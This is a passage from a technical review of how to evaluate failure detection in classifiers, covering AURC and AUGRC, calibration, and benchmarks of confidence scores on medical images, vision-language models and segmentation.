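In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, trace a flaw in AURC to the division by the number of accepted cases, which is tiny at low coverage. Suppose the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong and the next several hundred are right. The selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one case, 50% at two and 10% at ten. AURC averages in all of these values, although a clinic would have little use for a system that accepts only ten scans in a thousand.

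When N cases are ranked from most to least confident, an error at position *t* adds (1/N)(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds 0.0075, almost 11 times the 0.0007 added by an error in the middle.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each error for a very large population. If a share *G* of all cases has lower confidence than a given error, its weight is −ln(1 − *G*). The weight is 0.7 in the middle of the confidence ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit.

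As a result, AURC can improve even when accuracy and failure AUROC both get worse. Traub and colleagues showed this with constructed rankings of 20 predictions, in which one system had lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than another but a better AURC. They found the same contradiction in real results on CIFAR-10, where one method had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors had very high confidence.

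The researchers found that many of the photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label. AURC may therefore magnify mistakes in the reference labels. This is a concern when testing medical classifiers, because radiologists can disagree about the correct diagnosis.

### AUGRC

The remedy is to divide by all cases instead of the accepted ones. Traub and colleagues call the result the generalized risk:

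Generalized risk(τ) = (1/N) Σ e_i 𝟙[g_i ≥ τ]

Generalized risk is the share of all incoming cases that become silent failures, as in the last column of the five-case table. It describes the whole system before anyone knows which scans it will accept. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, so it remains the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted.

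AUGRC is the average of the generalized risk over all levels of coverage, or the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. It lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also follows directly from the accuracy, acc, and the failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

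To see why, draw two cases at random and use the confidence of the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second case is then a silent failure, meaning that it is wrong and has the higher confidence. This can happen in two ways:

- The first case is right, the second is wrong, and the second has more confidence. The probability is acc × (1 − acc) × (1 − failure AUROC).
- Both are wrong, and the second has more confidence. The probability is half of (1 − acc)².

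A better confidence score can reduce the first term to zero, but only a more accurate classifier can lower the second. The next table applies the formula to the invented scan classifier, before and after retraining, and to the two methods on CIFAR-100.

| System | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Ranking term | Floor | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, before retraining | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0230 |
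| Scans, after retraining | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.0153 | 0.0113 | 0.0266 |
| Photographs, dropout averaging | 0.755 | 0.875 | 0.0231 | 0.0300 | 0.0531 |
| Photographs, ConfidNet | 0.733 | 0.889 | 0.0217 | 0.0356 | 0.0574 |

Averaged over all levels of coverage, the original scan classifier lets through 23 silent failures per 1,000 scans, and the retrained one almost 27. Retraining reduced the failures caused by imperfect ranking by 2.7 per 1,000 scans, but it raised the floor, the number that would remain even with perfect ranking, by more than 6. To match the original, the retrained system would need a failure AUROC of about 0.91.

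The two CIFAR-100 methods rank in the same order by AUGRC as by AURC. Traub and colleagues measured an AUGRC of 0.0531 for averaging and 0.0575 for ConfidNet, almost exactly what the formula gives. But in other comparisons, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of their six datasets.

### Calibration and ranking

Many papers on uncertainty report calibration, which is a different property from ranking. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts *n* predictions into *M* groups by their stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_m predictions in group *m*:

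ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | accuracy of group m − average confidence of group m |

Bernhardt and colleagues used their artificial pair of models to show that ECE can be misleading about failure detection. The second model is overconfident because it replaces every confidence *p* with 0.9 + 0.1*p*. In 10,000 simulated predictions, the ECE was 0.02 for the well-calibrated model and 0.45 for the overconfident one, but both had a failure AUROC of 0.82.

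A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which scans to refer. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every prediction, its ECE is zero, but its failure AUROC is 0.5.

Some measures mix the two properties. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises a classifier for giving the true class a low probability, and the Brier score uses squared differences. If p_i is the probability of the true class in case *i*, p_ic is the probability of class *c*, and y_ic is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

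NLL = −(1/N) Σ log p_i

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

Both need class probabilities, so the comparison cannot include a Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues add that these measures make it hard to tell whether a method improved the ranking or the calibration. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores and feature distances for image classifiers, reports failure AUROC, AURC and calibration separately.

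A clinic needs calibrated scores if a doctor is going to read "80%" and act on it. To decide which scans to refer, it only needs a good ranking and past cases with known diagnoses. It can then choose a threshold that refers 20% of those cases, or one that keeps errors to at most 5% of the accepted cases. Such a threshold may stop working when the images change. In an experiment with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues found that the error rate stayed within the set limit on new images like the old ones but began to exceed it on corrupted images.

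Bernhardt and colleagues also conclude that temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate a classifier, has no effect on failure detection, but this is guaranteed only with two classes. The method divides all class scores by the same constant before the softmax, and with three or more classes this can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose that in image X the top class leads one rival by 2 and the other by 20, while in image Y it leads both rivals by 3. The softmax confidence is 0.88 for X and 0.91 for Y. After division by 2 it is 0.73 for X and 0.69 for Y, so a clinic that refers the least confident cases first would now refer Y before X.

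### Should researchers judge the score alone or together with its classifier?

Bernhardt and colleagues considered but rejected risk-coverage curves. An ensemble, which averages several separately trained classifiers, usually makes fewer errors than a single classifier. Its risk-coverage curve is therefore lower even if its confidence scores are no better at finding its remaining errors. A reader could mistake this gain in accuracy for a gain in failure detection.

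They used failure AUROC instead, together with the share of errors that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 80% of correct predictions. Where possible, they also kept the classifier the same across methods, for example by training every model with dropout even though only one confidence method needed it. In their tests, ensembles were more accurate than single models but not consistently better at detecting failures, a difference that AURC alone would have made harder to see.

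Jaeger and colleagues start from the fact that a hospital receives a classifier and a confidence score together. A developer can prevent a silent failure by improving either one. They argue that if a confidence method makes its classifier worse, the method's result should reflect that.

A study of rare diseases supports their position. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026) asked language models to diagnose patients from lists of clinical findings. For very rare diseases, the best of eight small models put the right diagnosis first in only 4.6% of cases. If a system accepts one case in ten, even a perfect confidence score cannot then make more than 46% of the accepted diagnoses correct, because there are not enough correct ones. Yet one of the models had a failure AUROC of 0.90 and would have looked promising if judged on that figure alone.

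The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Jaeger and colleagues also want researchers to hold the network architecture and training procedure constant, with some exceptions, so that unrelated differences do not distort the comparison. When two confidence scores rate the same classifier's predictions, acc has the same value in the AUGRC formula for each, so AUGRC always ranks the two scores in the same order as failure AUROC. The dispute matters only when a method changes the predictions, as ensembles and dropout averaging do.

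Failure AUROC hides the damage to the retrained scan classifier, while a joint measure could lead a developer to discard ConfidNet even though it ranked the errors on CIFAR-100 better. The developer might get better results by combining the averaged predictions with a ConfidNet-style score, but would think of this only after seeing accuracy and ranking separately. Since AUGRC can be calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC, a paper can easily report all three. A hospital choosing between finished systems should give more weight to AUGRC, and a researcher trying to improve confidence scores should look first at failure AUROC.

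### Removing familiar errors from new-class tests

Jaeger and colleagues make one exception to their rule that every error should count. When they test a score on new classes, they remove the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. If they kept those images and labelled each by whether it was an outlier, the test would penalise a score for flagging them, as happened to detector Q. Labelling them as failures instead would mix two problems in a test meant to measure one.

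Removing errors on familiar images from the usual OOD test changes how methods rank. DeepGamblers trains a classifier to withhold predictions when unsure. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, its confidence score fell from first of 12 to eighth, while dropout averaging rose from tenth to sixth. In a separate test on familiar iWildCam images, dropout averaging had a failure AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the DeepGamblers score. This fits the objection to the outlier label, since the DeepGamblers score was worse at detecting errors on familiar images and had benefited from their inclusion in the OOD test.

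The exception turns the test into OOD detection on a set of images from which errors on familiar cases have been removed. Every remaining familiar image is classified correctly and every outlier incorrectly, so the failure label and the outlier label are identical. A hospital cannot remove such errors from its own images, so it also needs the result on familiar cases, which Jaeger and colleagues report separately.

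They still recommend AURC for new-class tests, so that a less accurate classifier gets a worse result. But the result then depends heavily on the number of outliers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94.3% of 9,000 familiar images. When they removed the familiar errors and added 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the test was 45.9%. When they instead added 26,032 pictures of house numbers, the same classifier's accuracy was 24.6%.

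AUGRC has the same problem. At an accuracy of 24.6%, the lowest possible AUGRC is 0.284, and Traub and colleagues measured 0.291 for the softmax baseline. Nearly all of that figure comes from the researchers' choice of how many house numbers to include. AUGRC can still help compare methods on the same test, but not results across different tests.

### Criticism of AUGRC

AUGRC's formula fixes how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. For a classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.80, one extra percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC as much as almost three extra points of failure AUROC. This weighting comes from averaging over every level of coverage, so a hospital that intends to accept the classifier's predictions for 80% of cases has no particular reason to adopt it.

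*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a problem with comparing policies by the area under their selective-risk curves. A policy can have the better average because it does very well at 50% to 70% coverage, but miss more serious cases than its rival at 80%, as happened in one of the study's experiments. AUGRC can have the same problem because it also averages over coverage.

AUGRC also isn't an independent check on the failure AUROC, because each can be calculated from the other when accuracy is fixed. Neither measures how the system performs at the threshold a clinic will use.

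Traub and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They propose using AUGRC to develop and compare methods, and selective risk at a chosen threshold to judge a particular application. Where some levels of coverage are irrelevant, they suggest computing the area under only part of the curve.

AUGRC in its usual form also treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that no measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers can reflect that some errors are more serious than others. If a missed tumour and a harmless false alarm swapped places in the ranking, AUGRC would not change.

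*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) also warns that the method of calculating the area under the curve can decide which of two systems ranks higher. In the five-case table, drawing straight lines between the points gives an AUGRC of 0.16, as the formula does, while averaging the last column gives 0.20. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but it is larger for less accurate classifiers, so it can reverse a close comparison.

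Medical studies still use AURC, which has similar problems. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports AURC for five splits of its data and notes that pooling the predictions before calculating AURC can give a noticeably different value, because each split has its own calibration.

Tied scores are another source of error. At limited numerical precision, a computer rounds many very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. For one large network on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured a failure AUROC of 0.86 at the standard 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. The classifier and its predictions were the same, so a researcher using 32-bit precision would have underrated the softmax baseline by 0.09.

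## Which scores catch the errors of image classifiers?

Three benchmarks published in 2022 and 2023 compared confidence scores from separate research traditions on how well they detected classifier errors. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline. But in one test on skin lesions, a classifier with that baseline was about as reliable as a coin toss.

### The scores compared

Most scores either rework the classifier's output or measure something about its internal features.

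| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Takes the probability of the predicted class |
| Entropy | Measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes |
| DOCTOR | Combines the squares of all the class probabilities |
| Maximum logit | Takes the highest class score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities |
| Dropout averaging | Averages many runs of one network, each with random parts switched off |
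| Ensemble | Averages several separately trained networks |
| Laplace approximation | Treats the trained weights as uncertain and estimates how other plausible weights would change the output |
| SWAG | Records how the weights vary during training, then samples and averages similar networks |
| DUQ | Replaces softmax with the distance from an image's features to the centre of each class |
| TrustScore | Compares the distance to the nearest training case of another class with the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class |
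| ConfidNet | Adds a small network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class |
| DeepGamblers | Trains the classifier with an extra option to withhold its prediction |
| DeVries and Taylor's method | Trains the network to output a confidence value beside its prediction |
| Mahalanobis distance | Measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, scaled by their spread |

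Some of these scores rank cases in the same or nearly the same order. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, entropy and DOCTOR depend only on the higher of the two probabilities, so they rank cases exactly as the softmax baseline does. Even with ten classes, *ShiftGuard* reports a rank correlation between entropy and the softmax baseline that rounds to 1.000.

### Six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores: the softmax baseline, DOCTOR, dropout averaging, ensembles, Laplace, SWAG, DUQ, TrustScore and ConfidNet. Their six datasets contain colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. The test sets range from about 150 ultrasound scans to 42,670 retinal photographs. The researchers trained each classifier five times from different random starting points, and built each ensemble from three of the five.

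The best score on each dataset reached a failure AUROC above 0.75, so the scores contain useful information about errors. But at thresholds that accepted 80% of correct predictions, the systems still accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

None of the elaborate scores consistently beat the softmax baseline. The result was the same with two other network designs, though that comparison left out three methods that take a lot of computation to retrain. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the features of the different classes overlapped more. Even ensembles improved accuracy only slightly, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells. DUQ sometimes made the classifier itself less accurate, as on breast ultrasound, where its accuracy was 56%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

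The benchmark was meant to cover only familiar images, but the colon tissue images are a partial exception. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the training and test images come from different clinical centres. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), who traced the same images in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, describe a milder change: the patients, collection period and staining batches differ, but one institution contributed to both sets.

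### Adding a wide range of shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a larger benchmark, FD-Shifts, from six datasets: wildlife photographs, everyday objects, lymph-node tissue, house numbers, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the scores on familiar images and under several shifts, including 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unseen variants of known classes, images from a hospital not used in training, and new classes.

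The classifiers were either convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, or vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. With both types, a softmax probability was the best score or close to it on every test without new classes, sometimes as the plain baseline and sometimes with dropout averaging.

The vision transformer allows a direct comparison between the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

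| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, no shift | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| Lymph-node tissue from an unseen hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| Unseen variants of CIFAR-100 classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| House numbers with digits absent from training | 147 | 124 |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.7 | 48.8 |

On tissue from the unseen hospital, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, was about 6% with the softmax baseline and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better when a house-number classifier was shown photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the error rate for both scores in that test comes from the number of foreign images, which no score can change, so the Mahalanobis distance improved the ranking by more than the small gap between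 the two rates suggests.

A score that outperforms another on photographs may not do so on X-rays of unfamiliar diseases. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well scores separated familiar images from new classes. When they tested a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs on images of house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance had an outlier AUROC of 0.98, against 0.94 for softmax. They then trained a classifier to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and tested it on X-rays of fractures. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.58 and softmax 0.68. In another X-ray test, with different diseases, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.53 and softmax 0.46.

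ODIN did much better on the X-rays, at 0.84 and 0.86. This method alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, then uses the top probability as its score. But the second classifier misread 24% of its familiar X-rays. An outlier test counts accepting those X-rays as correct, so ODIN's result doesn't show that it would catch the errors.

### "No consistent winner" does not mean that softmax always wins

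On the lymph-node tissue, the only medical images in FD-Shifts, ConfidNet beat the softmax baseline when both used convolutional networks. Its AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) was 5.0 against 10.1 on familiar tissue, and 132 against 143 at the unseen hospital. The ranking reversed on familiar wildlife photographs, where ConfidNet scored 143 and softmax 62, so testing on only one of these datasets would not have shown which method was better on the other.

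Dropout averaging gave equally uneven results. It usually helped convolutional networks, but with the vision transformer it raised the figure for the unseen hospital from 62.5 to 304. Results on this dataset also varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs of the convolutional network, twice as many as for most other datasets.

They also tested the popular theory that one dropout-based score reflects uncertainty from inherently ambiguous images, while another reflects uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data. The ambiguity score generally worked better on familiar images, as expected. But the training-data score had no corresponding advantage under distribution shifts, so a clinic could not use the two scores to tell why a prediction was doubtful.

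### How rounding weakens the softmax baseline

The comparison is fair only if the computer stores softmax probabilities with enough digits. Suppose there are two classes, and the predicted class scores 18 points higher than the other before softmax in one image and 30 points higher in another. The predicted class's probabilities are then below 1 by about 0.000000015 and 0.0000000000001. At the standard 32-bit precision, the computer rounds both to exactly 1, so the two images tie.

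Top probabilities often round to exactly 1 in accurate networks, where the top class tends to lead the others by a wide margin. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 82% of the top probabilities became exactly 1 at 32-bit precision, compared with 2% at 64-bit. On everyday objects, the share at 32-bit was 53%, and the extra precision reduced the softmax AURC × 1,000 from 4.56 to 1.89. At the standard 32-bit setting, softmax would therefore have looked almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance, which scored 4.71.

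Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem after storing class scores at 16-bit precision to save disk space. They recommend converting the scores to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant first. Conversion is safer because division can change the ranking when there are more than two classes. A hospital that receives only a rounded percentage from its supplier can do neither. If the software displays "100%" for half of all scans, the hospital cannot rank those scans by confidence.

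### What AUGRC changed

Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 scores from FD-Shifts by AUGRC, which, unlike AURC, does not give too much weight to very confident errors. The order of the methods changed a good deal. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth to third, and on familiar images of everyday objects, dropout averaging fell from third to seventh.

The main finding was still that no score consistently beat the softmax baseline, although dropout averaging improved the baseline in most settings. The re-ranking covers only convolutional networks and leaves out the Mahalanobis distance, so it doesn't retest the comparison on the vision transformer.

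AUGRC also shows clearly how a new hospital affects performance. On familiar lymph-node tissue, the DeepGamblers score averaged 3.5 silent failures per 1,000 images, compared with 8.1 for the softmax baseline. At the unseen hospital, DeepGamblers averaged 124 and softmax 91. Selecting the best score on familiar images would therefore have led to a worse choice for the new hospital.

### Why the softmax baseline is hard to beat

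Classifiers are trained to give each image's true class a high probability. When similar images have different labels, a classifier does best by dividing the probability between the classes. If six out of ten X-rays with a certain faint opacity show pneumonia, a well-trained classifier gives each one a pneumonia probability of about 0.6. It labels all ten as pneumonia and gets four wrong, but the low probability already indicates that each prediction could easily be wrong.

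Many errors on familiar images are of this kind. In *ShiftGuard*, a classifier of everyday photographs most often mistook dogs for cats and cats for dogs. Distance to the training images is less useful here, because an ambiguous image may lie close to many of them. The distance gave some information about errors, but it ranked them less well than softmax did, and combining it with confidence and entropy ranked them worse than confidence alone. That result comes from a single training run on one set of photographs.

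Softmax scores miss an error when the image lies far from the boundary between classes, on the wrong side, because the network then gives the wrong class a high probability. Dropout averaging or an ensemble can help only if the outputs of the different versions of the network differ, and all the versions may have learned the same misleading feature.

### From 0.5% to 49%

Bungert and colleagues tested nine scores on four biomedical tasks with deliberately introduced shifts. For chest X-rays, they held out one of three public collections as the new site. For fluorescence microscopy of cells, they held out ten of 51 laboratory batches. The other two tasks were to classify skin lesions and CT images of lung nodules as benign or malignant. For both, they held out unusual variants, such as nodules with a spiky surface, and for skin lesions they also held out images from particular clinical centres.

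The next table gives the AURC of the softmax baseline as a percentage.

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.69 | 8.18 | Not tested | 12.1 |

No score from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. Softmax with dropout averaging performed best overall, but the gains were small. On chest X-rays from a new site, for example, it reduced the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%.

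For skin lesions, blurred images and new clinical centres did little harm, but unseen lesion types raised the AURC about ninety-fold. Under this shift, the best of the nine scores, DeVries and Taylor's method, had an AURC of 45.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing benign or malignant at random with an uninformative confidence score.

The figure does not show how much of the damage came from the classifier and how much from the score. A result of about 49% could come from a classifier that misread half the lesions and had a useless score, or from one that misread 81% of them and had a perfect score. Either way, the system would be unusable for these lesions, and its excellent result on familiar lesions would have given no warning.

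Results also differed between two examples of the same kind of shift. DeVries and Taylor's method worked best on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York but did worse than others on images from a hospital in Barcelona. Dropout averaging helped on brightened chest X-rays but hurt on darkened ones. A successful test at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a score will work at another.

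### A malignant lesion with benign features

To find out why the scores failed, Bungert and colleagues built a tool that plots each image by the classifier's internal features and displays the most confident errors. When they plotted the skin images from New York, some malignant lesions lay deep inside the cluster of benign ones. These were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training set, and so looked more like its benign lesions.

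The classifier wrongly called the lesions benign, and ConfidNet gave some of these predictions high confidence. Both relied on the same features, and the lesions' features resembled those of ordinary benign cases. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same features would probably have missed the errors too, because the lesions lay close to the benign training images in feature space.

In the test with unseen lesion types, the classifier also mistook some benign lesions for cancer because they had the rough skin and irregular outlines it had learned to associate with cancer. Brightening an image could cause a similar error by making the skin around a malignant lesion look smoother and paler. Even without a shift, the tool revealed a confident error deep in the benign cluster. The researchers suggest that the lesion was a rare type or was mislabeled.

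Some silent failures were less extreme. In the New York example, most lay at the border between the benign and malignant clusters, where confidence should be low, but ConfidNet was overconfident. In another case, from a new clinical centre, softmax gave a wrong prediction low confidence, while DeepGamblers gave it high confidence. So a specially trained score can miss errors that softmax catches.

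The plots help explain individual failures but cannot show how common each type is. The tool compresses the features to three dimensions, which can distort distances, and the researchers looked at selected examples.

### Does the finding hold for vision-language models?

Nothing published since has clearly overturned the finding for ordinary classifiers. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely detect failures better than simple ones. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are a harder case because they can express confidence in several ways.

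A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and a softmax gives each possible token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter is the closest equivalent of the softmax baseline. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with seven other scores on 12 models, using 1,680 questions about medical images split equally among eight types of imaging.

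The probability of the answer letter was among the best scores for 11 of the 12 models. It usually did better than agreement, for which the researchers had a model answer each question ten times and counted how often it chose the most common answer. But even the best result was modest, as these three models show:

| Model | Accuracy | Failure AUROC, answer probability | Failure AUROC, agreement |
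|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The softmax finding therefore holds here as a ranking of methods, but the best score is still too weak to rely on. Scores for MedGemma, which Google trained specifically on medical data, were close to chance. The only proprietary model tested was GPT-4.1-Mini, from 2025. The scores may well separate errors from correct answers better in stronger models, since they tended to work better where a model was more accurate. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they worked best on MRI, where the model answered 69% of questions correctly. On tissue slides and endoscopy, where its accuracy was 32% to 34%, no score had an AUROC above about 0.60.

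Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but the models' average uncertainty rarely rose to match. This resembles a new-class shift, except that the models still had a correct option to choose. Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted which correct answers would become errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the answer probability identified them with an AUROC of 0.65.

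### When a model states its confidence in words

A hospital using a model through an online service may not have access to token probabilities. It can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that number may be uninformative. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested several models on brain MRI and found that their average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were confident errors. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong.

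Confidence scores can still separate errors from correct answers when confidence on errors is high, as long as confidence on correct answers is higher. Sinhal and colleagues tested whether it was when they had MedGemma and Gemma-3, the general-purpose model behind it, classify more than 17,000 patches of colon tissue. Neither model was accurate enough to use. MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of the patches, and its failure AUROC was 0.50 on one set of patients and 0.53 on the other. With so many ties, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.55 even if it had ranked the other patches perfectly. Gemma-3 used nine different confidence values and reached 0.70.

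The wording of the prompt explains much of the difference. The researchers had chosen their prompt for accuracy, without looking at confidence. When they tried a prompt with step-by-step instructions on a subset of the patches, MedGemma's stated confidence became about as useful for choosing patches to refer as Gemma-3's had been. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) also reports a failure AUROC of 0.50 for confidence stated in a single query about colon tissue. Results like these apply to a model together with its prompt, so a hospital that rewrites the prompt has to test the confidence again.

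Token probabilities can contain information that the probability a model states in text lacks. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) compares the two for MedGemma on chest X-rays. For collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.92 with token probabilities and 0.72 with stated probabilities. These figures measure how well the model separates patients with and without the disease, not how well it detects its own errors. In the colon study, MedGemma's token probabilities were not a reliable substitute for its stated confidence. They did better on one set of patients, but the advantage reversed for patches where the 20 most likely tokens included every tissue class.

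### Repeated answers and internal probes

Agreement was more useful on the colon tissue than in the multiple-choice test. Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma to classify 1,800 patches from each set of patients, using five prompts. Compared with referring patches at random, referring those with the least agreement raised the average accuracy among accepted patches by about 12 percentage points on the first set and 11 on the second. When the prompts differed only in wording, the gain was 10 points on the first set and too uncertain to establish on the second.

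Agreement between repeated answers may also be the better choice for long answers, which have no single token to represent the whole. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models on open-ended questions about general images. Scores based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning were best at ranking errors, clearly ahead of token probabilities, while stated confidence was close to guessing. The test did not include radiology reports, which are also long free text.

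A model's answers can be consistent for the wrong reasons. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study by Sadanandan and Behzadan in which a medical model gave almost perfectly consistent answers to rephrased questions while barely using the image, relying instead on the wording and on what is generally common. Such errors resemble the one on the malignant lesion with benign features, because the model makes the same mistake on every repetition.

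A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) describes several probe designs for predicting whether an answer is correct. The simplest uses one hidden state. Another learns to distinguish the states produced by the real image from those produced by a blank one, which is a sensible check against answers that ignore the scan.

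Probes sometimes recover information that is missing from a model's written answer. In *MedProb* (2026), a probe trained to answer the medical question itself was sometimes right when the model's written reasoning led to a wrong answer. The probe helped most with simple visual questions, such as which organ an image shows. When both the probe and the written answer were wrong, the researchers concluded that the model had failed to capture the relevant detail in the image. A safeguard could refer cases where the two disagree, but it would miss these shared errors.

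A probe can also learn to detect a treatment instead of the disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested probes for collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. For the model Lingshu, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 on a standard X-ray collection but 0.60 when the researchers removed the positive cases with drains, which left only 92 drain-free cases. The probe had partly been detecting the treatment. It reached 0.85 on a second collection, so it had also learned something about the disease.

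Khanmohammadi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of probes with other scores, testing nine scores on five vision-language models and three sets of medical questions. According to *Answer or Defer?* (2026), the scores differed most among high-confidence answers, which are the ones a clinician would act on. Sinhal and colleagues report that if a hospital tolerated errors in 20% of the accepted answers, it could use the best score to automate about a quarter of the radiology cases and almost none of the pathology cases.

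## Do shift detectors catch failed segmentations?

Segmentation failure is a matter of degree, so whether an outline counts as failed depends on the Dice score that researchers choose as the cut-off, and that choice can decide the result. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested two networks that outlined the liver on the same 352 MRI scans, both with an average Dice score of 0.90. At a cut-off of 0.95, 349 of one network's outlines failed. The other network had only one outline above 0.95, so the researchers lowered its cut-off to 0.80, and only seven failed.

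A graded risk avoids the cut-off:

Risk = 1 − Dice score

An outline with a Dice score of 0.8 has a risk of 0.2. A good confidence score ranks outlines from low risk to high. The selective risk is the average risk of the accepted outlines rather than their error rate.

The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for small objects than for large ones. Drawing a square one pixel too far to the right gives a Dice score of 0.99 if the square is 100 by 100 pixels, but 0.67 if it is 3 by 3. When the position of the boundary matters most, researchers can use the normalized surface distance instead. This is the share of the two boundaries that lies within a set tolerance of each other, such as 2 millimetres, so higher is better despite the name. The risk is again one minus the score.

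### Six datasets and one test

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that segmentation research has the same mismatch between aim and test that Jaeger and colleagues had found in classification. Their benchmark uses six datasets and scores every method on the risk of the segmentations it accepts.

| Dataset | Test images | How they differ from the training images |
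|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single MRI slices | 1,565 | Four artificially distorted copies of each of 313 slices |
| Brain tumour, 3D MRI | 100 | Half show low-grade tumours, which were uncommon in training |
| Heart MRI | 450 | 390 come from makes of scanner absent from training |
| Prostate MRI | 92 | 86 come from other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 109 | 70 come from other institutions |
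| Kidney tumour, CT | 122 | No deliberate difference |

Median Dice scores on familiar scans were around 0.9, and the shifts lowered scores on average. But the networks failed on some familiar scans, especially in the kidney and Covid-19 sets, and segmented some shifted scans well.

The methods differ in what they examine:

- *Pixel uncertainty* measures how undecided the network is about each pixel, using entropy, and averages the results. Pixels along a boundary are nearly always uncertain, so a large tumour can look doubtful only because its boundary is long. Some variants ignore the boundary or use only the least certain patch of the image.
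- *Quality regression* trains a second network to look at a scan and its outline and predict the Dice score.
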